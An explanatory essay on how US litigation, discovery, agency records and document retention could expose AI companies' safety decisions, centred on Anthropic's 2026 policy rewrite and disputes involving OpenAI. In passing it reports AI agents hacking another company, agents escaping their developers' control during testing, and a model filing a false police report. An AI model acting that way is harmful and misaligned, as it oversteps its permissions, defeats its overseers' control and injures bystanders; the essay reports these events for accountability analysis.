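# Civil discovery and litigation as the record of corporate AI safety decisions

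## What an administrative record is, and what AI companies have instead

Civil discovery is the stage of a United States lawsuit in which each side must give the other the documents and testimony that bear on the dispute. It has become one of the main ways for outsiders to learn how an AI company made a safety decision, including who proposed it, who objected and what evidence they had. When a federal agency relaxes a safety standard, it must be able to show a court the materials it had before it when it decided, which lawyers call the administrative record. An AI company has no such duty when it relaxes its safety policy, meaning its own written rules on testing, approving, restricting or releasing models. California now requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially change a safety framework, but the emails, board minutes and memos behind the change normally stay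 inside the company.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a change of this kind on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. Anthropic first published the policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. Williams and Freund compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had described the earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". That commitment implied a pause whenever the safeguards were not ready, and version 3.0 has no such language.

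How much Anthropic gave up is debatable. From the second version on, a footnote in the old pledge allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company would still delay if it had clear evidence that it alone led the field with a highly capable model, or strong evidence that every competitor near that level could show its risks were contained. But Anthropic moved the protection of model weights against state-level thieves from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It also dropped its promise to make a written case that it had mitigated the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Both changes count as loosening, which here means a change or exception that permits what the policy forbade, or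 that removes or weakens a required test, threshold or approval.

Anthropic published the full text of the new policy, a first Risk Report, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and a post explaining the change. In the post, Anthropic (2026) named three difficulties: the capability thresholds had proved too ambiguous to tell when a model had crossed one, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a company acting alone might find it impossible to put the highest safeguards in place. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, published a much longer personal account the same day, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), which defended the change and answered some twenty likely objections.

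Karnofsky also mentions, in passing, internal documents and conversations. He began pushing for the change in February 2025, so a year of argument preceded it. People sent private feedback on previews of the text. Staff discussed whether the Roadmap goals would have the same force once the threat of a pause was gone. Karnofsky has a private document on when a pause would be right. Anthropic published none of this, nor any drafts, board minutes or account of the advice it received from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in who sits on the board.

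Without those papers, it is hard to tell which reason mattered most in the decision. Anthropic listed the political climate among its three difficulties, and in the policy itself it attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which a developer that pauses alone lets less careful ones take the lead. Karnofsky, writing for himself and not the company, denies that a new realization about regulation prompted the change and points first to design flaws in the old policy. These accounts are compatible but emphasize different reasons, and a critic would want to know which one the board heard.

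The timing is also awkward. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research-automation threshold that would have triggered the written case. It said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a more demanding one. Karnofsky writes of "an enormous amount of pressure" under the old policy to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. Drafts and minutes might show whether the approaching threshold hastened the rewrite, but no public document does.

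### How an agency's record works

When a federal agency writes or repeals a rule, its file usually holds the proposal, the public comments, the studies and data the staff relied on, and the final decision and the reasons for it. If someone challenges the decision, the agency compiles the file, an official certifies it, and the agency submits it or a certified index to the court. Judges presume that a certified record is complete unless the challenger brings good evidence that it is not.

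The court then reviews the decision on that file and, with rare exceptions, on nothing else. The leading case is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for an interstate highway through a public park in Memphis, although the statute barred this where a "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. He issued no findings, and the government relied on affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court found these an inadequate basis for review and sent the case back for review on the full record that was before the Secretary when he decided. Review is limited this way because Congress gave the choice to the agency, and the judge's job is to check whether the agency reasoned properly from what it had. A judge who took new evidence on the merits would in effect be making the decision again.

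The rule against after-the-fact justification, which bars an agency from defending a decision with reasons it did not rely on at the time, goes back to *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a utility company's managers from profiting on stock they bought during its reorganization, and it based the order on principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers offered other arguments drawn from its experience of the industry, but the Court would not consider them because the Commission had not based its order on them. The rule does not stop an agency from reaching the same result again for new reasons. The Commission did so, and the Court upheld its new order in 1947.

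*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the rule to the withdrawal of a policy. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ended a program that shielded from deportation people who had come to the country as children, saying the program was unlawful. Nine months later a new Secretary issued a memo adding policy reasons. The Court disregarded them because the Department had not made a new decision, and without one it could only explain its original reason more fully. The Department lost on that original reason because it had not considered keeping part of the program or weighed how much people had come to rely on it.

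Courts are no more lenient when an agency relaxes a safety rule than when it adopts one. In 1981 the federal highway-safety agency scrapped a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seatbelts. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that this was arbitrary because the agency had given no reason for not simply requiring airbags. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it dropped radiological and nuclear risks from the policy's categories, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text. They guess that the company no longer thinks these risks are likely to end in catastrophe. That may well be right, but an agency would have had to state its reason.

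An agency's file can leave out much of how a decision was made. Drafts, staff recommendations and internal arguments are generally covered by a privilege for deliberative papers, and the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Oceana v. Ross* (2019) that such papers are not part of the record, so the agency need not even list them. Courts look beyond the record only in exceptional cases. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce had said he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The trial judge allowed discovery beyond the record, which showed that the Secretary had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had gone looking for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived"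 and sent the matter back.

An agency would probably also have withheld some of what Anthropic kept private, namely the drafts and the internal objections. But it would have had to assemble the evidence it considered, certify the file and defend the decision before a judge on the reasons it gave.

### Five tests for a record

These cases and the federal statutes that require agencies to preserve their records yield five tests that apply equally well to companies and agencies.

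1. The decision-makers wrote down their reasons when they decided, before anyone challenged them.
2. The file holds everything they had before them, including evidence that pointed the other way.
3. The file identifies the decision it supports and the people who took it.
4. The file survives, unaltered, until someone comes to review it.
5. A reviewer can read it while a reversal would still make a difference.

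The fifth test is timing. The census ruling mattered because it came in late June 2019, just before the forms were due to go to print. A ruling a year later would have come too late to change them.

Version 3.0 appears to pass the first test, since the reasons were published on the day the policy took effect. It only partly passes the third. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, but no vote or date of approval is public. Old versions of the policy remain on the company's website, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified. This is good practice for preserving published texts. The company decides how long to keep its internal papers, subject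 to any legal duties that bind it.

The record is weakest on completeness, which is odd because Anthropic has documented smaller changes better. When it narrowed its security standard in May 2025 to exclude sophisticated insiders, it published a marked-up comparison with the previous text and gave its reasons in the changelog. It also published comparisons for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. For version 3.0, the changelog has only two sentences, one calling the update a comprehensive rewrite and one linking to the post. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not have helped much, but outsiders such as Williams and Freund had to work out what had been removed, and they did so after the policy was already in force.

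Anthropic's closest equivalent to an agency's file is the Risk Report, which version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced. Every three to six months, the company must publish its assessment of its models' risks, with its evidence and its reasons for going ahead. Separate internal reviewers comment on the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, and the report and the internal comments then go to the board and the Trust. This produces a dated record with identifiable approvers, but only for decisions about models, because changes to the policy itself follow another route. The public version of the report may be redacted and omits the internal comments. The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic judges that it has redacted the report significantly. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust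 authority to request an outside review.

The record is just as thin when a company decides to tighten its safety measures. On November 30, 2026, the month it listed its shares on the Nasdaq, Anthropic announced that it had pushed back training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Chief executive Dario Amodei called the delay proactive and said no incident had triggered it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Rumors had spread over the weekend that the company had found a way to use AI against encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed and some experts thought overblown. Amodei may be entirely right that no incident triggered the delay, but readers cannot check.

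### What a lawsuit does instead

A civil suit against a company starts without a file, and the parties build one as the case proceeds. The plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The company usually responds with a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California's state courts), which asks the judge to end the suit because the claims fail in law even if the alleged facts are true. If the judge refuses, discovery normally goes ahead in full. The two sides demand documents, send written questions and take depositions, in which a witness answers a lawyer's questions under oath before trial and a reporter transcribes the answers. The case then goes to trial or, far more often, settles, and a settlement can leave most of the documents out of public view. *Chenery* doesn't apply here, so a company may defend its decision with reasons that nobody mentioned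 at the time. The plaintiff can respond by confronting the company's witnesses with their own emails.

### Leaks, whistleblowers and testimony

Much of what outsiders know about safety decisions at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, came from people who left rather than from lawsuits. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had co-led its team on controlling future, far more capable systems, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported his posts alongside a reply from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, who said the company could delay releasing a model that had not met its safety standard. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that OpenAI had promised Leike's team 20 percent of its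 computing power. Allocation records could quickly show whether the team got it, but neither Leike nor OpenAI produced any in that exchange.

Press reporting got closer to internal documents. Transformer's article relayed reports that Ilya Sutskever, Leike's co-lead, had compiled a list of 20 occasions when he believed Altman had misled executives. Readers learned that the list existed and roughly what it was about. In *Musk v. OpenAI*, Sutskever later had to answer questions under oath about his complaints against Altman.

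Legislatures have heard specific and alarming accounts from former employees of AI companies. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. In October 2026, recently departed employees of AI companies took their warnings to the New York City Council. Such witnesses can describe what they saw, but they usually cannot bring the incident log or the memo in which a manager decided to accept the vulnerability. Congressional committees can subpoena these documents, so they are limited more by will than by power. In the summer of 2024, a group of senators wrote to Altman asking him to answer questions about safety by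 August 13, as NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported, but a letter, unlike a subpoena, does not legally require a reply.

Companies sometimes open their files voluntarily. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the episode. They published their findings within weeks of the hack, when a lawsuit would barely have started. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, and he wants legislation to require them. But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily, and that access relies on employees who could lose their jobs.

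Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Korbak had been the main technical contact with METR. In posts that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni called the firings pretextual and invited the company to write to him with specifics,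 according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns and says it remains committed to outside evaluators.

Nobody can tell from public statements who is right. As in the census case, critics call the stated reason a pretext, and testing the reason in that case took compelled documents and testimony. If one of the three sued and the claim survived a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff's lawyers could demand the investigation file, the messages in which managers discussed the firings, and the policy the researchers had supposedly broken. They could also question OpenAI's head of safety under oath, where lying would be perjury, and ask follow-up questions. Leakers and press offices choose what to release, but a party in discovery has to hand over relevant documents even when they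 hurt its case, unless it can claim a privilege, and those documents come with dates, senders and recipients. Discovery also produces testimony from the people who made the decision, who are seldom the ones who resign and speak to reporters.

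## Who can sue over a loosened safety policy

Discovery is open only to the parties in a lawsuit. To reach it, a plaintiff must normally have suffered an injury that the law recognizes and must state a claim that survives a motion to dismiss. Loosening a safety policy usually hurts nobody right away, because the company's models behave as they did the day before. Any harm may come months later or not at all. Most safety policies are also voluntary, so a company that drops part of one seldom breaks a contract.

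### Injury and plausibility

In federal court a plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that has happened or is about to happen, that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. The Supreme Court applied this requirement strictly in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, while the other 6,332 files stayed inside the company. The Court held that only the 1,853 could claim damages for TransUnion's careless procedures, because an error in a file that was never sent out had harmed nobody. A risk of future harm can support a request for a court order if it is imminent and substantial, but it does not by itself support damages. A newly loosened safety policy that has not yet harmed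 anyone would therefore probably not support damages either.

Standing requirements can also keep courts from reviewing an agency's decision. When the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its safety conditions for the abortion drug mifepristone, doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion challenged the change. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing. They neither prescribed nor took the drug, and the associations could not create an injury by spending money to oppose the agency. The Court therefore did not consider whether the administrative record supported the FDA's decision.

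An injured plaintiff must also plead facts that make the claim plausible. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers alleged that regional phone companies had secretly agreed to stay out of one another's territory, but their main supporting fact was that each company had stayed out. The Supreme Court found this insufficient, partly because discovery costs so much that companies may settle weak cases to avoid it. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court confirmed that the rule covers all federal civil suits. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man detained after the September 11 attacks, alleged that his treatment resulted from a discriminatory policy approved by the Attorney General and the FBI director. The Court set aside his bare assertions, found that the remaining facts did not plausibly show a discriminatory motive, and said that a plaintiff "armed with nothing more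 than conclusions" does not get discovery.

A plaintiff who suspects that a company had a bad motive for loosening its policy cannot, before discovery, demand the emails containing the facts that would make the suspicion plausible. The plaintiff has to rely instead on leaks, whistleblowers and the company's own incident reports. California drew on OpenAI's disclosures when it sued the company in November 2026, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

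Suing can be easier in state court. California courts are not bound by the federal standing rule, and a judge ruling on a demurrer takes the pleaded facts as true without asking whether they are plausible. A plaintiff there can also request documents ten days after serving the suit, before any ruling on a demurrer, though the company may ask the judge to postpone the requests.

### Charitable-trust claims

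OpenAI began as a charity, and a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business. The people who run a charity must use its assets for its stated purpose. If they don't, California law lets the attorney general sue, along with the charity's own officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorizes. The plaintiff must plead that the assets were committed to a particular charitable purpose and that the people in charge diverted them from it. If that purpose includes developing AI safely, board minutes, safety-team budgets and launch reviews are relevant to whether those people followed it.

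Elon Musk, a co-founder and donor, got to trial this way, but lost because he had sued too late. Members of the public can only petition the attorney general. The Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) reports that during the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic groups cited the new evidence in asking California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the deal that had allowed OpenAI's for-profit restructuring. A plaintiff also can't easily force the attorney general to take part. MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025) reported that Musk had brought Bonta into his suit and that Bonta had asked the judge to dismiss him from it.

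Bonta's deal with OpenAI may matter more than charity law if the company loosens its safety policies in the future. The deal binds OpenAI to security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). If OpenAI weakened that committee, Bonta could presumably sue over the broken commitment without finding anyone the change had hurt.

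### Product liability and negligence

People injured by a product, and the families of people it killed, can sue the maker. To claim strict product liability, they must plead that a defective design or the lack of an adequate warning caused the injury. To claim negligence, they must plead that the company owed them a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it.

These claims make many kinds of safety documents relevant. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. The jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible. A stricter rule that the company used to follow is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, and the memo relaxing the rule may show what the company knew about the danger. Test results, launch approvals and user complaints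 are relevant for the same reasons.

Most private suits over harm from chatbots take this form. Tech Policy Press' *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) listed seven new product-liability suits against OpenAI that month, three months after the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. Suits of this kind can only bring out documents after someone has been hurt.

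### Consumer-protection suits

State attorneys general can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices without showing that any particular consumer lost anything. This makes consumer-protection law the best fit for a loosened policy that has not yet caused harm. In a deception case, the state pleads that the company made public claims likely to mislead people. The key documents show what employees knew when the company made those claims.

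California Attorney General Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, makes the company's internal rules part of the dispute. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but in fact broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If the case reaches discovery, the state can ask for those policies and for any exceptions that managers granted. Bonta also calls the testing a public nuisance, a claim about harm to a whole community. He wants a court order, any profits gained through the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.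 No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June 2026. It accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. That would be hard to prove without the warnings themselves. In September, Florida asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight more states sued in October over ChatGPT's effects on its users.

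Private plaintiffs have a harder time than public prosecutors. Since 2004, California has required them to have lost money or property before suing under its unfair-competition law. That requirement will matter in the suit that four nonprofits brought on November 12, 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm their technology causes. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*.

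The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which a doctors' association had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The spending must serve a mission the group already had, and the cost of the lawsuit doesn't count. A federal court would probably reject the nonprofits' argument for the same reason the argument failed in the mifepristone case.

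### Suits between rivals

A company can sue a competitor for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute. It must plead that the competitor made a false or misleading statement of fact in commercial advertising, and that the statement hurt its sales or reputation. Vague boasts about being responsible don't count as statements of fact. If the competitor's statement was about safety, the evidence behind it becomes relevant, including test results and internal doubts about them.

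Rivals have other reasons to sue, but those suits are less likely to reach safety files. Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone and its effect on competition. A company that sues a rival over safety claims must expect the rival to request its safety files in return. Investors who relied on misleading safety statements may have securities-fraud claims.

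### Investigative demands and the FTC's probe

Government investigators can compel documents without filing a lawsuit or finding a victim. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. Private plaintiffs, under *Twombly*, must generally allege facts that make their claim plausible before they can get discovery.

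The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has two main ways to get information from companies. It can issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers and testimony about a possible violation. It can also order companies to supply information for a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, about the effects of chatbots on children. These studies can take years, but the agency can use what it learns to open an investigation (Claims Journal, 2025).

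The FTC is now using civil investigative demands on AI companies. It opened its current probe in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. A senior official told Reuters that the probe is industry-wide and covers Anthropic, OpenAI and the research group METR, as relayed by Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). On October 14 the agency sent each company a demand, more than 50 pages long, for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Those categories appear broad enough to include documents on Anthropic's rewrite of its policy.

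Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on October 26. People at other AI companies received similar demands, though the agency would not say whether OpenAI's executives were among them. Anthropic warned prospective investors that the probe could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. As of November 4, the FTC had announced no date for the testimony and no legal action against either company, according to Infobae.

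The public may never read what the FTC collects. Federal law exempts the material from freedom-of-information requests and lets the agency disclose it only in limited circumstances, such as in a case it brings in court. Congress can also request it. Since 2023, the FTC has been investigating whether ChatGPT violates consumer-protection law, so any public record may take years to appear.

States have comparable powers, and several have used them since the Hugging Face hack. Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the company in September (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

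California's experience suggests that a subpoena may not yield much from a reluctant company. California Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Investigators can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, or they can sue and use discovery. Bonta sued about two months later.

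His complaint did make one of the answers public. According to NPR, OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly.

### Defenses and liability shields

Time limits are the simplest of the defenses that can end a well-pleaded suit before discovery. In California a person generally has two years to sue over a physical injury and four years under the unfair-competition law. But a judge will usually dismiss a suit as late only if the complaint clearly shows it was filed too late. When the parties disagree about what the plaintiff knew and when, the case normally continues, which is why Musk's late claims still produced a large public record.

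Arbitration clauses may keep customers out of court. OpenAI's consumer terms have required users in the United States to take disputes to private arbitration unless they opt out. Arbitrators usually allow less discovery than courts, and arbitration creates no public court file. Such a clause does not bind a state attorney general, and it normally does not bind a bystander who never accepted the terms.

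Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. It fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the answers, and it is even less applicable to an agent that breaks into another company's servers. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. When the company asked a federal judge in Florida to dismiss the suit, it relied on the First Amendment rather than Section 230, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

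In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to accept that argument so early in the case. She also rejected the company's position that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product-liability claims because strict liability covers only products. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Other courts could disagree, but a plaintiff can reduce that risk by also pleading negligence, which does not depend on whether the app is a product.

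The First Amendment can also delay discovery in California, where state law lets a defendant sued over its speech on a public issue file a special motion to strike. The motion freezes discovery until the judge rules. If the law applies, the plaintiff must show a probability of winning, mostly with evidence it already has. A company might well argue that its published safety policy is speech of this kind, although the law exempts some commercial statements. It also exempts enforcement suits by the attorney general.

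Congress could close some of these routes. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's law. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give developers conditional immunity when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would instead classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue under federal law.

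Congress had not regulated AI by mid-November 2026, just after Democrats won control of it, according to Head Topics. Any bill it does not pass by early January 2027 lapses. If a future bill displaced only state laws written specifically for AI, ordinary injury and consumer-protection suits could continue. A bill that also displaced those general laws, or gave developers broad immunity, would keep many internal documents out of court.

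### Who could sue over Anthropic's dropped pledge

A member of the public might sue Anthropic to get the drafts and board papers behind its February 2026 decision to drop its pledge to pause. If she argued that the change made a catastrophe more likely, she would almost certainly lose in federal court, because she shares that risk with everyone else and could not show that it was about to injure her.

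A Claude subscriber might do better in a California court. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the state's Supreme Court allowed buyers to sue over locks labeled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts, because the buyers said they would not have bought the locks otherwise. The subscriber could say that she paid for Claude because of the pledge, but she would need to have actually relied on it and to plead that it was misleading when she paid. Anthropic announced the change publicly, and the old pledge already had its exception for competitors.

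Her best argument would concern the preceding year, when Holden Karnofsky was already pushing for the change and the pledge was still public. But one employee's proposal does not show that the company no longer intended to keep the pledge. The claim would probably fail, though a California judge might let it proceed to discovery.

Someone harmed by a Claude model would have a much clearer injury. In July 2026, according to Infobae, one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. If a report like that led officers to arrest an innocent person, that person could sue for negligence and ask how Anthropic had tested and monitored the model. To also get documents about the pledge, the person would probably have to argue that Anthropic would have paused the model under the old policy. That would be hard without evidence that the model had crossed one of the old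 thresholds before the required safeguards were ready.

OpenAI could claim that it lost customers to a competitor whose safety promise was misleading, but would struggle to connect any lost sales to the pledge. A charitable-trust claim is unavailable because Anthropic has always been a for-profit company. The nonprofits' suit is more promising because it already names Anthropic and challenges its plans for preventing harm. If the suit survives a demurrer, the plaintiffs would have a reasonable argument for seeking the papers.

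A state attorney general or the FTC would find it easiest to sue, since neither needs an injured customer and both can demand Anthropic's documents before deciding whether to sue. They could investigate whether the company kept advertising the pledge after its leaders had decided to abandon it. If they found no evidence of this in the documents, they would probably close the investigation, and the documents would stay confidential.

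## What is kept and what is deleted before a lawsuit

In discovery, a plaintiff can obtain only documents that still exist. Private companies in the United States have no general duty to keep their employees' ordinary emails and chats, although statutes set retention periods for particular kinds of records. Most large companies follow a retention schedule, which sets how long each type of file is kept before their systems delete it. *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) concerned the auditor of the energy company Enron, whose staff had shredded papers as investigators closed in. The Supreme Court accepted that companies adopt retention schedules partly to keep information from others, including the government, and saw nothing wrong with a manager telling staff to follow a valid schedule in ordinary circumstances.

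A company's freedom to delete records ends once it should reasonably expect a lawsuit. It then has a duty to preserve whatever is relevant, and its lawyers normally issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting material that may be evidence. Losing or destroying such material anyway is called spoliation. Courts developed the duty to preserve case by case. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) sets out what a judge can do about lost electronic evidence, but it "does not create a duty to preserve", as the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains.

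### A policy loosened two years before the injury

Suppose an AI company drops a required safety test in March 2027, and in March 2029 a chatbot released without that test gives a user advice that leads to a serious injury. The company deletes internal chat messages after 90 days and emails after a year, so the messages in which engineers argued about the test are gone by the summer of 2027 and the emails by the spring of 2028. When the user's lawyer writes to the company in 2029, the litigation hold preserves the text of the new policy, the board minutes and perhaps a slide deck that somebody kept. The lawyer can still question the people who made the decision, but after two years they may honestly not remember much.

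The company has probably done nothing wrong. Rule 37(e) does not apply to information lost before the duty to preserve began, according to the official committee note, reproduced on the legal blog e-Discovery Team. The plaintiff could argue that the company should have expected a lawsuit when it dropped the test, especially if an employee had warned in writing that someone would get hurt. But the committee cautioned judges against hindsight, and a general sense that chatbots attract lawsuits is unlikely to be enough to create the duty. Deleting the emails earlier than its own retention schedule allowed would not by itself show that the company had a duty to keep them for this case.

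Criminal law also limits what companies can delete. Since 2002 it has been a federal crime to destroy documents in order to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not started yet. Prosecutors have to prove intent to obstruct, which is hard when a system automatically deletes everything once it reaches a certain age.

A legal hold from an earlier dispute may happen to preserve documents needed in a later one. Because of the FTC's ChatGPT investigation and families' lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots, OpenAI probably has to keep many safety documents that a company with fewer disputes could delete. For Anthropic, by contrast, the FTC's demand for documents came about twenty months after Holden Karnofsky began pushing to rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic deleted chats after 90 days and had no earlier reason to preserve them, it could lawfully have deleted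 the chats from the first year of that debate.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to delete messages. Hackers can't steal deleted messages, which matters to AI developers worried about foreign spies. Deletion can also hurt the company. If the injured user claimed a design defect in California, the company might have to justify the design, and the deleted messages might have contained the engineers' good reasons for thinking the test unnecessary.

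### How Rule 37(e) works

Rule 37(e) took its present form in December 2015. Before then, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through carelessness was enough for an adverse inference, which is a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the law journal *Judicature*, lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among the courts that had said carelessness could be enough. The new rule settled the question for electronic evidence but did not change the law on physical evidence, such as a paper notebook.

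Suppose the company in the example receives the lawyer's letter in April 2029 but leaves automatic deletion running until July, and so loses chats from early 2029 in which engineers discussed complaints about the model. A federal judge would first ask whether the company had a duty to preserve those chats. The company knew from the letter that a suit was likely and what it would be about, so the duty had begun and covered them.

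The judge would then ask whether the company took reasonable steps to keep the lost files. The rule does not require perfection. A company that promptly issued a hold but lost files in a flood or a cyberattack would normally meet this standard. The judge also considers the cost of preservation and the party's experience with lawsuits, so a large AI company with its own legal department would have difficulty justifying a three-month delay in changing a deletion setting.

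Even then, the judge imposes no penalty if the company can restore or replace the chats. Someone may have pasted them into an email, or a contractor may have kept a copy. The judge can order extra discovery to look for copies, in proportion to how much the chats matter.

If the deleted chats can't be recovered or replaced, the judge considers prejudice, meaning whether the loss damaged the plaintiff's case. Nobody can read the chats to find out how important they were, so the rule lets the judge decide which side has the burden of proving prejudice or its absence. A judge who finds prejudice may do only what is needed to cure it. The judge could exclude a piece of the company's evidence that the chats might have contradicted, or let both sides tell the jury about the deletion, but could not normally bar all evidence for the company's central defense.

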